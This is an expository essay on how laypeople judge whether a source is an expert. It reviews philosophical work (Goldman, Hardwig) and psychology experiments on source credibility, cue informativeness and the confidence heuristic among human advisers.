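# How people judge whether a source is an expert, and how persuasive systems can exploit those judgements

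## Why laypeople judge experts by cues, and when a cue is informative

Most people regularly act on advice they cannot check, from doctors, mechanics, lawyers and now AI chatbots. They therefore decide how far to believe it by judging its source. Philosophers have written about this judgement since Plato, and psychologists have run experiments on it for most of a century. Nearly all of the older work concerns people judging other people.

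A surgeon tells a patient with a painful knee that she needs an operation. A rheumatologist, a doctor who treats joints without surgery, tells her that the operation would not help and that she should do six months of exercises instead. She cannot read the scan, does not know the clinical trials, and cannot take both doctors' advice. But she can see their diplomas, hear how sure each doctor sounds, find out whether each will keep explaining when she asks, and notice whether she leaves less worried than she came. These are cues, observable features of a source or an answer from which people infer something they cannot observe, such as knowledge. Whether she chooses well depends largely on whether the cues she relies on are more common among knowledgeable doctors than among others.

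### The novice and the two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*. For Goldman, a novice either has no opinions on the subject in dispute or does not trust them enough to use them. A patient judging two doctors is therefore in a different position from a third doctor, who could check their claims against what she already knows.

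Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. This answers general doubts about hearsay, but Goldman points out that it doesn't help the patient choose between two doctors who contradict each other. She may be entitled to believe either one but not both, so she needs evidence about the doctors. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert must be blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that the patient can lack the surgeon's reasons for operating and still have her own reasons for thinking that the surgeon's are good.

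Goldman also separates being an expert from having the reputation of one. An expert, in his sense, has many true beliefs about a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. A reputational expert is someone many people believe to be an expert, rightly or not. He lists five sources of evidence a novice might use to identify real expertise, without claiming the list is complete: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (which include credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

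The doctors' arguments are of limited help to a novice. Much of what a specialist says is "esoteric", Goldman's word for statements whose truth the novice cannot judge from her own knowledge. She is no better able to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. She can watch how well each doctor answers the other's objections, which Goldman accepts as evidence, though inconclusive, because practised debaters can seem better informed than they are.

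Agreement looks more promising. Suppose a second surgeon also recommends the operation. Goldman uses probability theory to work out how much this should move the patient. Write H for "the operation will help", X for "the first surgeon believes H" and Y for "the second surgeon believes H". The weight of their joint opinion is then a product of two fractions:

P(X given H) / P(X given not-H) × P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)

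The first fraction is the weight of the first surgeon's opinion alone, and the second is what the colleague's agreement adds. If the colleague always copies the first surgeon, the top and bottom of the second fraction are both 1, so his agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if he copies only four times in five, as long as he does so equally often when the first surgeon is right and when he is wrong, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. His agreement adds weight only if he is more likely to agree with a true opinion than with a false one, perhaps because he examined the knee himself, or because he looked for holes in the first surgeon's reasoning and found none. For the same reason, a thousand followers who would agree with a guru whether he was right or wrong add no weight to his opinion.

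David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is true in general. He says the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is sound when a follower is as likely to accept a false opinion as a true one, but real followers may not be like that. If someone is good at choosing whom to follow, his agreement is a little evidence that the opinion is true, even if he never examines any claims himself.

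Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. A medical school certifies a student when she has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental, so her diploma is the school's assurance that she agrees with it on those fundamentals. If the whole field is mistaken about one of them, students earn their diplomas partly by learning the mistake. Diplomas also don't help a patient choose between two doctors who both have them.

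Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. The surgeon, for example, earns money by operating. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing who paid for a study therefore helps a reader predict its conclusion, though the gap does not prove that anyone lied, since companies may choose to study the drugs that look best. A bias that an entire profession shares is much harder for an outsider to see.

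Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Scoring someone's past answers seems to require knowing the right ones, but novices can sometimes check a statement later that they couldn't assess when it was made. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a patient who could not have chosen the treatment can tell whether it worked. When there are many possible answers, repeated success is unlikely to be luck, so a doctor who repeatedly finds the right drug among tens of thousands must know something. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts trained, which is why credentials can be evidence of expertise.

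An expert's track record is hard to get. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often an expert witness has been right. The knee patient might ask around and hear from people who say they are better after the operation. But Goldman's test is whether treated cases recover faster than untreated ones, and many knees improve by themselves, so these reports don't tell her how those people would have done without the operation.

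### Whether the source knows, and whether it means well

Goldman's list mixes evidence on two separate questions. Half a century earlier, the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland and his associates had divided credibility into expertness and trustworthiness. Expertness is the extent to which an audience takes a communicator to be a source of valid claims. Trustworthiness is the audience's confidence that he intends to pass on the claims he considers most valid. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) make the same distinction in *Epistemic Vigilance*, where a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent. The surgeon may know a great deal about knees but recommend the operation to fill an empty slot in his schedule, while the rheumatologist may be devoted to her patients but ten years behind the research.

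Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how much a source's name changes the persuasiveness of the same text. They gave students in a Yale history class short articles on four current topics, and varied only the author or publication named at the end. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had. The main analysis used 61 students who completed questionnaires five days before the reading, straight after it and four weeks later. The net change towards the article's position was 23.0% of cases under a high-credibility name and 6.6% under a low-credibility one. The name affected students' opinions much more than their learning of the facts,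 as they answered 84.0% of quiz items correctly in the high-credibility condition and 81.5% in the low-credibility condition.

The source's effect varied by topic. The submarine article moved a net 36% of readers under Oppenheimer's name and none under *Pravda*'s, while on the future of cinemas a film-gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. The effect also faded. A month later, the students tended to have separated the content from its source, and they came to accept material they had at first discounted. The comparison cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of honesty, because Oppenheimer was the stronger source on both. A review of five decades of such experiments, *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), found that credible sources generally persuade more, though under certain conditions they persuade less.

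People do not keep the two questions as separate as theorists do. Shelly Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates before arguing for an unrelated proposal. Students who read the praise rated him as more likable, as intended, but also as more expert and less biased. His opinion of undergraduates is not evidence of what he knows about sleep, one of the topics he went on to discuss. Psychologists call this spillover the halo effect. LibreTexts' *Who Do We Listen To*, a textbook chapter, gives the sensible rule that inferring one good quality from another is legitimate only where a strong, objective connection links the two.

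### When people go by cues

Chaiken's larger aim was to find out when people rely on the source at all. She distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through a message's arguments and ask whether they support the conclusion, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule to something easier to observe. Such a rule, called a heuristic, lets people judge without full evidence, for example by assuming that experts are usually right or that people tend to agree with those they like. Systematic processing is more reliable but takes more effort, so Chaiken expected people to use it when the matter was important to them. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a parallel theory, with a "central" and a "peripheral" route to persuasion. Chaiken cites their early finding that the strength of the arguments made more difference to people whom the issue affected.

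In her first experiment, the administrator gave either two arguments or six, and half of the students expected to discuss his topic at a later session. Among students who did not expect a discussion, the likable administrator shifted opinion by 2.59 points on a 15-point scale and the unlikable one by 1.18. Among those who did, the shifts were 2.48 and 1.88, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the number of arguments had a larger effect than likability. These results support the theory less strongly than they appear to, because the direct test is whether expecting a discussion changed the effect of likability or of the number of arguments, and neither change was statistically significant (p = .25 and p = .24).

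A second experiment, with 80 students, compared five arguments from an unlikable speaker with one argument from a likable speaker. Here the interaction between the speaker and how soon the proposal would affect students was significant. Students whom it would not affect for years moved 4.68 points for the likable speaker and 2.18 for the unlikable one. Students whom it would affect soon moved 2.78 points for the likable speaker and 3.73 for the unlikable one, but that difference was not significant by itself. So there is decent evidence that people with little at stake follow a source they like, but weaker evidence that people with much at stake disregard the source and go by the arguments.

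The knee patient has a strong motive to weigh the arguments, but she can't learn to read a scan in time. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) note in *The Effects of Source Credibility* that most theories of persuasion predict the source will matter more when people have either little motivation or little ability to think a message through. A result from Chaiken's first experiment fits this. The more expert the students thought the administrator was, the more their opinions shifted, and the correlation was about as strong among those with something at stake (.25) as among the others (.29). The causation may partly run the other way, since people who have been persuaded may then credit the source with expertise. Still, the result gives no sign that perceived expertise stops mattering when people have something at stake.

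It can also be sensible for a novice to go by the source. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper in the debate Goldman began, says that when experts conflict, a novice can broadly either assess the issue or assess the people who testify about it. It treats the first option as extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. A patient who spends a weekend reading about cartilage and then overrules both doctors has processed the question systematically, but may well end up worse off.

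Researchers disagree about how carefully people assess their sources. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found signs that people believe first and doubt afterwards. They showed volunteers invented facts, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted volunteers during a "false" signal, the volunteers tended to remember the statement later as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to care what a Monishna is. When other researchers ran similar experiments with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

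They propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which guard against misinformation and constantly run alongside understanding. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people don't fear collisions because everyone pays a little attention to everyone else. Vigilance can concern the content of a message or its source. A listener who believes that Gil is a doctor, and then hears that he is 22, notices a conflict with what she knows about the length of medical training, and has to give up one belief or the other. Vigilance towards content therefore depends on background knowledge. The knee patient has almost no relevant knowledge, so has to rely mostly on vigilance towards the source.

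Sperber and colleagues note that it takes effort to match trust exactly to the person, the topic and the circumstances, and that people often settle for a general impression. In an experiment they cite, by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, people judged the trustworthiness of strangers' faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at .73 with ratings that others made with no time limit. This shows that people form these impressions quickly and consistently, but not that the impressions are correct. Research on lie detection has found that even trained people are bad at spotting liars from their behaviour, including when the liars are three years old. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that several of their assumptions are speculative. The claim that people monitor their sources seems well supported, but they may not do it well.

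### The cues that people name

Biermann and Taddicken (2026), in *However I Judge it*, showed 33 laypeople real YouTube videos about COVID-19 and asked them to think aloud as they judged whom to trust. Some of the speakers were experts and others were "feigned experts", who presented themselves as experts without having the expertise. All 33 participants treated the speaker's stated background, such as a degree or an affiliation, as crucial. They also compared each speaker with their existing idea of how a scientist talks and behaves, and they relied on such cues especially when they did not know the channel.

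On the whole this worked, and participants found the feigned experts less trustworthy than the real ones. But a feigned expert who mentioned a suitable background and also looked like an expert or used scientific jargon could win their trust. A study of 33 interviews is too small to estimate how often people make such mistakes, and people asked by a researcher to judge trustworthiness are probably more alert than people watching videos at home. The interviews do show which cues people use, and that a speaker with the wrong qualifications can supply several of them.

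Some cues are informative. In *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) had one group of people answer general-knowledge questions and describe pictures, for example of basketball. A second group read pairs of descriptions and guessed which writer knew more. In one condition, they picked the right writer 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. From the study's description of its set-up, the writers appear to have had no reason to fake anything.

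### What makes a cue informative

An informative cue is one that is more common when the source knows than when it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this definition into arithmetic. In terms of odds it reads:

odds of expertise after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of experts who show the cue / share of non-experts who show it)

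In an invented population of 1,000 advisers, 200 are experts. Before seeing any cues, a listener should put the chance that a given adviser is an expert at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each of three cues (say, a calm voice, a ready explanation and a mention of experience) appears in 80% of experts and 20% of non-experts, so it is four times as common among experts. Seeing one cue multiplies the odds by 4, to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. The effect of seeing the other two depends on how the three cues are related.

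| What the listener observes | Experts who fit | Non-experts who fit | Chance that the adviser is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One cue | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Three independent cues | 102 | 6 | 94% |
| Three cues that always occur together | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Three cues that non-experts show as often as experts | 102 | 410 | 20% |

"Independent" here means that among experts, and likewise among non-experts, having one cue makes an adviser no likelier to have another. Each of three independent cues multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 × 1/4, or 16 to 1. Cues that always occur together multiply the odds by 4 only once, however many of them the listener counts. The arithmetic is the same as for the copying surgeon, with features of one person in place of opinions from several. In practice, it is easy to count such cues separately by mistake.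 A single course in public speaking can give a person a steady voice, a fluent answer and good eye contact, and an audience that takes these for three separate signs of knowledge will put the probability of expertise at 94% instead of 50%.

The last row shows what happens when non-experts learn the cues, which can happen gradually. If the share of non-experts who show each cue rises from 20% to 40%, an adviser who shows all three independent cues has a 67% chance of being an expert. When the share reaches 80%, the same as among experts, the cues carry no information and the chance returns to the base rate of 20%. The absence of a cue also becomes less informative. In the original population, an adviser without a calm voice has only a 6% chance of being an expert, but this too moves to 20% as more non-experts learn to sound calm. Because the cues look and sound the same as before, a listener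 who learned their value in the original population will still put the chance at 94% when an adviser shows all three, and nothing in the conversation will correct her.

Real cues may well shift the odds by less than a factor of four. In the study by Bower and colleagues, readers picked the more knowledgeable of two writers 65% of the time, which moves even odds to 65 to 35, a factor of about 1.9.

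### Why the cost of faking matters

Non-experts have good reason to learn whichever cues listeners reward, so a cue stays informative only if something stops them, usually the money, effort or risk involved. Suppose a faker gains G if people believe him, spends C in money and effort to produce the cue, and has a probability p of being exposed, which would lose him L. Faking is worthwhile when G > C + pL. A real expert hopes for the same gain, but spends almost nothing extra to produce the cue and has nothing to fear from exposure. This difference makes the cue informative. A cue that is equally expensive for everyone doesn't reveal expertise. For example, a marble waiting room shows that a practice is rich, but not that its doctors are good, because good and bad doctors would spend the same amount on it.

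The cues in front of the knee patient vary a lot on this measure. Anyone can buy a white coat. A medical licence is harder to fake because the state keeps a register and punishes people who claim a licence falsely, so C, p and L are all substantial. Sperber and colleagues describe such institutions, which test competence, publish the result as a certificate and penalise false claims to it, as an organised form of vigilance. They add that the procedures can be inadequate or corrupt, but do give the public clear evidence that is easy to get. A long public record of correct answers is even harder to fake, since the surest way to produce one is to know the answers. People who fake one usually do it by hiding their failures.

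Reputation also works through p and L. Sperber and colleagues point out that the long-term losses from misleading people one keeps meeting can exceed the immediate gains. A family doctor who bluffs has more to lose than a clinic that sees each patient once, because she will see the same patient, and the patient's relatives, again. An untrue "as a virologist" in an online video is easy to say and carries little risk, since the speaker will never meet the viewers and few of them will look him up. Yet a speaker's stated background was the only cue that all of Biermann and Taddicken's participants considered crucial. They had presumably learned its value in settings where false claims are penalised.

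People can easily fake an expert's manner. Goldman reports the legal scholar Scott Brewer's remark that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in courts that hear paid expert witnesses. Any penalty for a confident manner comes later, if the claim turns out wrong and someone remembers who made it. Game theorists have modelled when the prospect of such a penalty is enough to keep advisers honest.

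The penalty also depends on the listeners. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Dan Sperber (2013) defends the view that speakers are honest largely because their hearers are vigilant, which the philosopher Kourken Michaelian had questioned. If Sperber is right, an informative cue is something like a public good. Each person who checks a licence or remembers a bad prediction raises p a little for every faker, which also benefits people who never check anything. It also follows that cues become less informative when listeners stop checking them.

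### Judging a source and judging an answer

The points above concern the choice of a source. Goldman also includes the use of expertise in his description of the layperson's task, which is to decide who has the greater expertise, or who "has better deployed his expertise to the question at hand". A person can judge well who has more expertise and still have no idea who has applied it better to the question.

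Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time and gives every answer in the same assured tone. He is a better choice than an adviser who is right 60% of the time, and if assured advisers are right more often than hesitant ones, his tone was a fair reason for choosing him. But a listener can't use his tone to tell which 10 of his 100 answers are wrong. He sounds equally sure whether he is right or wrong, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1 divided by 1, and the chance that a particular answer is right stays at 90% after the listener notices how sure he sounds.

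An adviser whose manner varies is more useful, even if he makes just as many mistakes. Suppose he hesitates over 6 of his 10 wrong answers and 9 of his 90 right ones. A listener who gets a second opinion whenever he hesitates will check 15 answers and catch 6 errors. Of the other 85 answers, 4 are wrong, so about 95% are right. With the unvarying adviser, she can only check every answer, none of them or a random selection.

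It therefore helps to distinguish trust, the belief that a source is competent and means well, from reliance, which is acting on what it says. Trusting the adviser who gets 90 of 100 answers right is reasonable, but acting on one of his 10 wrong answers is overreliance if the listener would have done better to reject or check it. Whether she would have depends on how much effort checking takes and how bad the mistake would be, so we can't tell from her trust alone.

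Sperber and colleagues suggest that people adopted Google because they had seen it work, and that few users knew how it ranked its results. Observed success is a track record, the kind of evidence that Goldman rates highest, and it supports consulting the search engine again. It doesn't establish that today's top result is correct, so the user still has to read the page with some vigilance.

The knee patient is in the same position once she has chosen. Suppose she has good reasons for choosing the surgeon. He has done the operation many times, his former patients are walking, and the hospital publishes its results. She now knows that he is usually right. But if he recommends every operation in the same level voice, she cannot tell from his voice whether he is wrong about hers. She would need something that differs between his good and bad recommendations, such as an independent reading of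 the scan by a doctor who has not heard his opinion.

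## Confidence as a cue between people

The knee patient can hear her surgeon's expressed confidence, which is how sure he sounds. It may differ from his felt confidence, which is how sure he is privately. Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and accuracy. If a surgeon tells 100 patients he is 90% sure that the operation will help, he is well calibrated if it helps 90 of them and overconfident if it helps only 60.

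A patient can learn something about a surgeon's knowledge from his tone only if the surgeon feels surer when he knows more, and sounds surer when he feels surer. The first condition can fail even if the surgeon is honest, because he may misjudge how much he knows. The second can fail even if he judges it correctly, because he may bluff.

Confidence can be badly calibrated and still be informative. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, asked 32 people to pick a suspect from nine photographs using a computer-made portrait. With good portraits, people chose the right face 73% of the time and were on average nearly two-thirds sure of their choices. With poor ones, they chose it 7% of the time, less often than by random guessing, yet they were still more than a third sure. The researchers picked the portraits for this contrast, so the figures don't show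 how overconfident people usually are. But they do show that someone choosing between two people may only need to know which is surer. The knee patient, deciding whether to have an operation, also needs to know how often someone who says "90% sure" is right.

### When it pays to follow the more confident person

In 1995, J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen modelled when people benefit from deferring to whoever sounds surer, a rule they called the confidence heuristic. Pulford and colleagues illustrate the model with two friends, Ava and Ben, who have shared interests but unequal information. They are choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and found one much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Both friends want to eat at the better place, but would rather eat together at the worse one than fail to agree and miss the meal. Each speaks with confidence in proportion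 to what they know, so Ava sounds surer. Ben takes this as a sign that she knows more and accepts her choice, even if she never mentions her sister, and they end up at the better restaurant.

A simple payment scheme shows why neither friend has a reason to bluff. Suppose Ava and Ben each earn 40p if they agree on the right answer, 20p if they agree on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagree. Ava's preferred answer has probability *a* of being right, and Ben's has probability *b*.

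Agreeing on Ava's answer: 40a + 20(1 − a) = 20 + 20a pence each, on average

Agreeing on Ben's answer: 20 + 20b pence each, on average

If a is 0.7 and b is 0.2, they earn 34p each by following Ava and 24p each by following Ben. Ben could win the argument by exaggerating, but he would earn 10p less, so they need no outside penalty to keep them honest. Thomas and McFadyen proved more generally that when people's interests coincide in this way, the rule reliably leads to the best joint choice.

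The model also works only if people express confidence on roughly the same scale. If Ben says "definitely" when he is 60% sure and Ava says "probably" when she is 90% sure, Ben will prevail even though Ava is more certain. Thomas and McFadyen assumed that people follow a social norm of speaking in proportion to their certainty, though Pulford and colleagues think the habit may be automatic or even instinctive. They cite work by Dan Bang and others, who found that group members tend to match their statements of confidence to a common scale. They also cite an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs judged visual contrast. The pairs' joint decisions improved only when they communicated, but improved even when no one told them who had been right.

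Thomas and McFadyen expected the rule to matter most when people cannot share their evidence directly. If Ava can explain her reasons and Ben can assess them, he doesn't need to rely on her tone. Someone who knows the answer to a reasoning problem can sometimes persuade the others by argument, without sounding especially confident.

The model doesn't apply to a used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for five more years. He probably does know more than the customer, but their interests differ. He earns his commission whether the car lasts five years or five months, so he does best by sounding sure about every car, and the customer can't learn anything about a particular car from his confidence.

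The dealer need not be lying. *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, by van der Weele and Schwardmann, describes an experiment in which people who could profit by persuading others talked themselves into higher confidence, which helped them persuade. An incentive to sell can therefore distort how confident the dealer feels as well as how confident they sound, so a customer who correctly judges that the dealer is sincere may still be misled. An article in The Conversation by the researchers who ran the portrait study makes a similar point about politicians, who can win votes by sounding surer than they should.

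Most professional advisers have interests that partly match their clients' and partly conflict with them. A surgeon wants the patient's knee to recover but also earns money by operating. Pulford and colleagues leave such mixed motives to future research, so their experiments test the rule of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge under conditions that favour it.

### Three experiments with unequal evidence

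The first experiment used the faces task with 56 students in pairs. Partners saw the same nine photographs but could not see each other's portraits. On the trials that counted, one partner had a good likeness of the culprit and the other had a portrait that did not closely resemble anyone. They talked face to face for up to two minutes, then each chose a suspect. The payments were the same as in the restaurant arithmetic above. Each student had the good portrait on some trials and the poor one on others, so a forceful personality could not explain the difference between the two.

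The second experiment replaced the faces with geometric shapes. Both partners saw the same two shapes and had to say which was closer in size to a third. They didn't know that the third shape differed slightly between them. One partner saw a shape close in size to one of the two, while the other saw a shape midway between the two in size. The third experiment used the shapes again, but half the pairs talked face to face and the others typed messages from separate rooms.

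| Task | Pairs | Agreed on the answer the strong evidence pointed to | Agreed on another answer | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine faces, face to face | 28 | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Two shapes, face to face | 41 | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Two shapes, face to face or by text | 39 | 85% | 10% | 6% |

Pulford and colleagues count agreement on the target answer as persuasion by the partner with strong evidence, and agreement on any other answer as persuasion by the one with weak evidence. This measure is rough, because if a student with a good portrait misread it and talked her partner into the wrong face, she would be counted as the one persuaded. With only two shapes to choose from, partners could also agree without persuading each other. In a pilot test, people working alone chose the target shape 90.5% of the time with strong evidence and 53% of the time with weak evidence. At those rates, two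 partners choosing separately would both pick the target on about 48% of trials and disagree about as often. Conversation raised agreement on the target to 86% and cut disagreement to 6%, so when partners would otherwise have disagreed, the one with strong evidence usually prevailed.

The results for faces support the rule less well. Partners with weak evidence chose the right face 60% of the time, compared with 7% for people who worked alone. But those with strong evidence chose it 66% of the time, compared with 73% alone. Some had apparently let a worse-informed partner talk them out of the right answer. The researchers note that faces gave the pairs much more to discuss, such as ears, hair and a possible earring, and that many pairs ran out of time.

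The researchers expected text chat to weaken the effect because it removes tone of voice, gesture and facial expression, but it made no significant difference (p = .78). With 39 pairs split between two channels, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the rule clearly does not depend on hearing or seeing the other person. The text conversations were very short and seldom mentioned confidence. In one exchange, a partner proposed shape A with a question mark, the other agreed, and the first confirmed.

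The pairs seem to have relied on timing instead. Partners suggested an answer first on 73% of trials when they had strong evidence and on 27% when they had weak evidence. Those who did so more often also persuaded more often, with a similar correlation for weak evidence (.43) and strong (.40). Speaking first without giving an answer was not linked to persuasion in this way, and often signalled doubt, as in "So which one do you think?" Among partners with weak evidence, the more dominant and less open-minded ones were more persuasive. So even when both partners want the same outcome, someone who knows little can prevail by answering first.

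The researchers conclude that knowledge made people confident and that this confidence persuaded their partners. Their design does not fully establish this, because they varied only the evidence and asked about confidence after the discussion, when agreement had presumably raised it. Confidence probably did account for much of the persuasion, since the shapes gave partners little else to go on. To isolate its effect, an experiment has to vary how sure an adviser sounds while holding the adviser's knowledge fixed.

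### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

In 2004, Price and Stone showed people two advisers who predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. Both advisers made the same predictions and were right 18 times out of 24, but one stated confidence levels about 15 percentage points higher. People preferred the more confident adviser, even though they saw the results. Price and Stone called this preference a confidence heuristic, apparently unaware that Thomas and McFadyen had already used the name. Their version describes how listeners behave, whether or not the adviser shares the listeners' interests.

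Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2007 and 2008 studies of fictional courtroom witnesses. When a witness made an error, participants lost much more faith in a confident witness than in a hesitant one. Under the researchers' calibration hypothesis, listeners initially presume that people's confidence matches their accuracy, so they trust confident speakers. Once listeners can compare confidence with the facts, they trust speakers who were confident only when they were right.

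Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the two sides disagreed because their participants differed in how easily they could check the advice. They asked people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, and rewarded accuracy with tickets for a $100 prize draw. After a first estimate, each participant read advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could then revise. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30%. Half the advisers of each kind were right about five people in a row, and the other half were wrong about all five by at least about 20 pounds.

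The researchers measured credibility with ratings of competence, trust and similar qualities. They measured influence by how far people moved towards the advice:

influence = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, read advice of 180 and settled on 171 would score 21/30, or 0.7.

In the first study, 184 participants learned each person's true weight after answering. Among advisers who were right, confident ones scored higher for credibility than hesitant ones (4.00 against 3.67). Among those who were wrong, confident ones scored lower (2.23 against 2.84). This supports the calibration hypothesis, but only for credibility. Advisers who were right had more influence than those who were wrong (0.84 against 0.54), and confidence made no significant difference to influence.

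The odds of five errors in a row help to explain the ratings. If errors are independent, an adviser who is right 95% of the time will be wrong five times running about once in three million attempts, and one who is right 30% of the time about once in six. Five errors therefore discredit the confident adviser's claim but are fairly consistent with the hesitant adviser's. An adviser whose "30% sure" is accurate should be right five times running only about once in 400 attempts, so participants also had strong evidence that the hesitant adviser who was always right was badly calibrated. Yet they hardly penalised him. In the second study, he scored 4.27 and his confident counterpart 4.41, a difference that chance could easily produce. Listeners seem to penalise overconfidence rather than poor calibration in general.

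The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some received this feedback free, some received none, and others could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, out of a maximum of two they could earn on each. "No difference" in the table means no statistically significant difference.

| Feedback on the adviser | Influence: confident / hesitant | Influence: right / wrong | Credibility: confident / hesitant | Credibility: right / wrong |
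|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 / 0.63 (no difference) | 0.82 / 0.53 | 3.40 / 3.62 (no difference) | 4.34 / 2.69 |
| None | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.79 (no difference) | 3.54 / 3.20 | 3.34 / 3.40 (no difference) |
| For sale | 0.77 / 0.54 | no difference | no difference | 3.35 / 3.06 |

When people got free feedback, they followed accurate advisers, and confident advisers who were wrong were again rated least credible (2.39). Without feedback, they followed confident advisers whether or not those advisers were right. When people could buy feedback, they rated advisers as more credible for being accurate but not for being confident. Yet the adviser's confidence determined how far they moved towards the advice, and they moved further when the adviser was confident.

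People given no feedback also relied on confident advisers more than they said they trusted them. They rated the credibility of the confident adviser who was right at 3.54, compared with 4.41 among people who had seen his record, but they moved about as far towards his advice (0.89 and 0.84). Sah and colleagues suggest that people may not be aware of how much confidence affects them. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that the participants had little else to go on. Following an adviser they doubted would still be sensible if their own guesses were worse.

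Confidence also discouraged checking. Participants bought feedback on a hesitant adviser an average of 1.58 times out of a possible five, compared with 0.63 times for a confident one. At least one purchase was made by 53% of those with a hesitant adviser and 35% of those with a confident one. Whether the adviser was right made no difference to how often they bought. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice the influence of hesitant ones (0.83 and 0.42). Among those who did, confident and hesitant advisers had nearly equal influence (0.67 and 0.68). This comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence because people chose whether to buy, and the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

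Not buying feedback was a reasonable choice. Feedback cost half the maximum winnings for a photograph and arrived only after people had given their final answer, so it could help only with later photographs. It also makes sense to check someone who claims to be 30% sure before someone who claims to be 95% sure, if both claims are honest. A bluffer benefits from this reasoning because his confidence makes his advice persuasive and also makes checking it seem less worthwhile.

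The results explain much of the disagreement between the two earlier lines of research, but Price and Stone's participants also had feedback and still preferred the more confident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Those participants apparently earned nothing for choosing well, so they may have paid little attention. Their two advisers also had identical records of right and wrong calls, and differed in confidence by only 15 points instead of 65. Participants could detect overconfidence only by comparing an adviser's stated probabilities with how often he was right over 24 predictions. Free feedback therefore protects listeners only when it is easy to interpret, and much real feedback is hard to interpret. Sah and colleagues note that political candidates and management consultants often make predictions that are too vague, conditional or distant for anyone to score.

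### Confidence as a commitment

*Confidence as an expression of commitment*, by Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, argues that speakers might be deterred from overstating their confidence, even when their interests differ from their listeners', if being wrong harms a confident speaker more than a hesitant one. A speaker commits to a message by accepting a penalty, often a loss of reputation, if it proves unreliable. The more confidently she speaks, the more she commits herself, which gives listeners a reason to believe her.

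In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident person and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident one. After they learned that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident person more, although both had made the same mistake. Two experiments also compared confidence with competence. People who had followed a confident adviser lost more trust in him after an error than people who had followed a competent one. The larger drop suggests that listeners hold confident speakers to what they said, rather than simply punishing anyone whose bad advice they took.

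Whether commitment deters bluffing depends on both the chance of exposure (p) and the loss from it (L). Vullioud and colleagues show that confidence raises L. But Sah and colleagues' participants checked hesitant advisers about 2.5 times as often as confident ones, which suggests that confidence also lowers p. At those rates, a confident bluffer would face a greater expected penalty than a hesitant one only if L were more than 2.5 times as large for the confident bluffer. The ratio will differ outside the laboratory, and some errors come to light without anyone paying for feedback, as when a customer's car breaks down in the first month after a dealer sold it.

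### Experts who hedge and listeners who reflect

Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, reported an exception to the confidence heuristic, which implies that sounding surer always helps to persuade. In their experiments, non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, while experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty. In their account, people find a hesitant expert incongruous, and the surprise makes them pay more attention to what she says.

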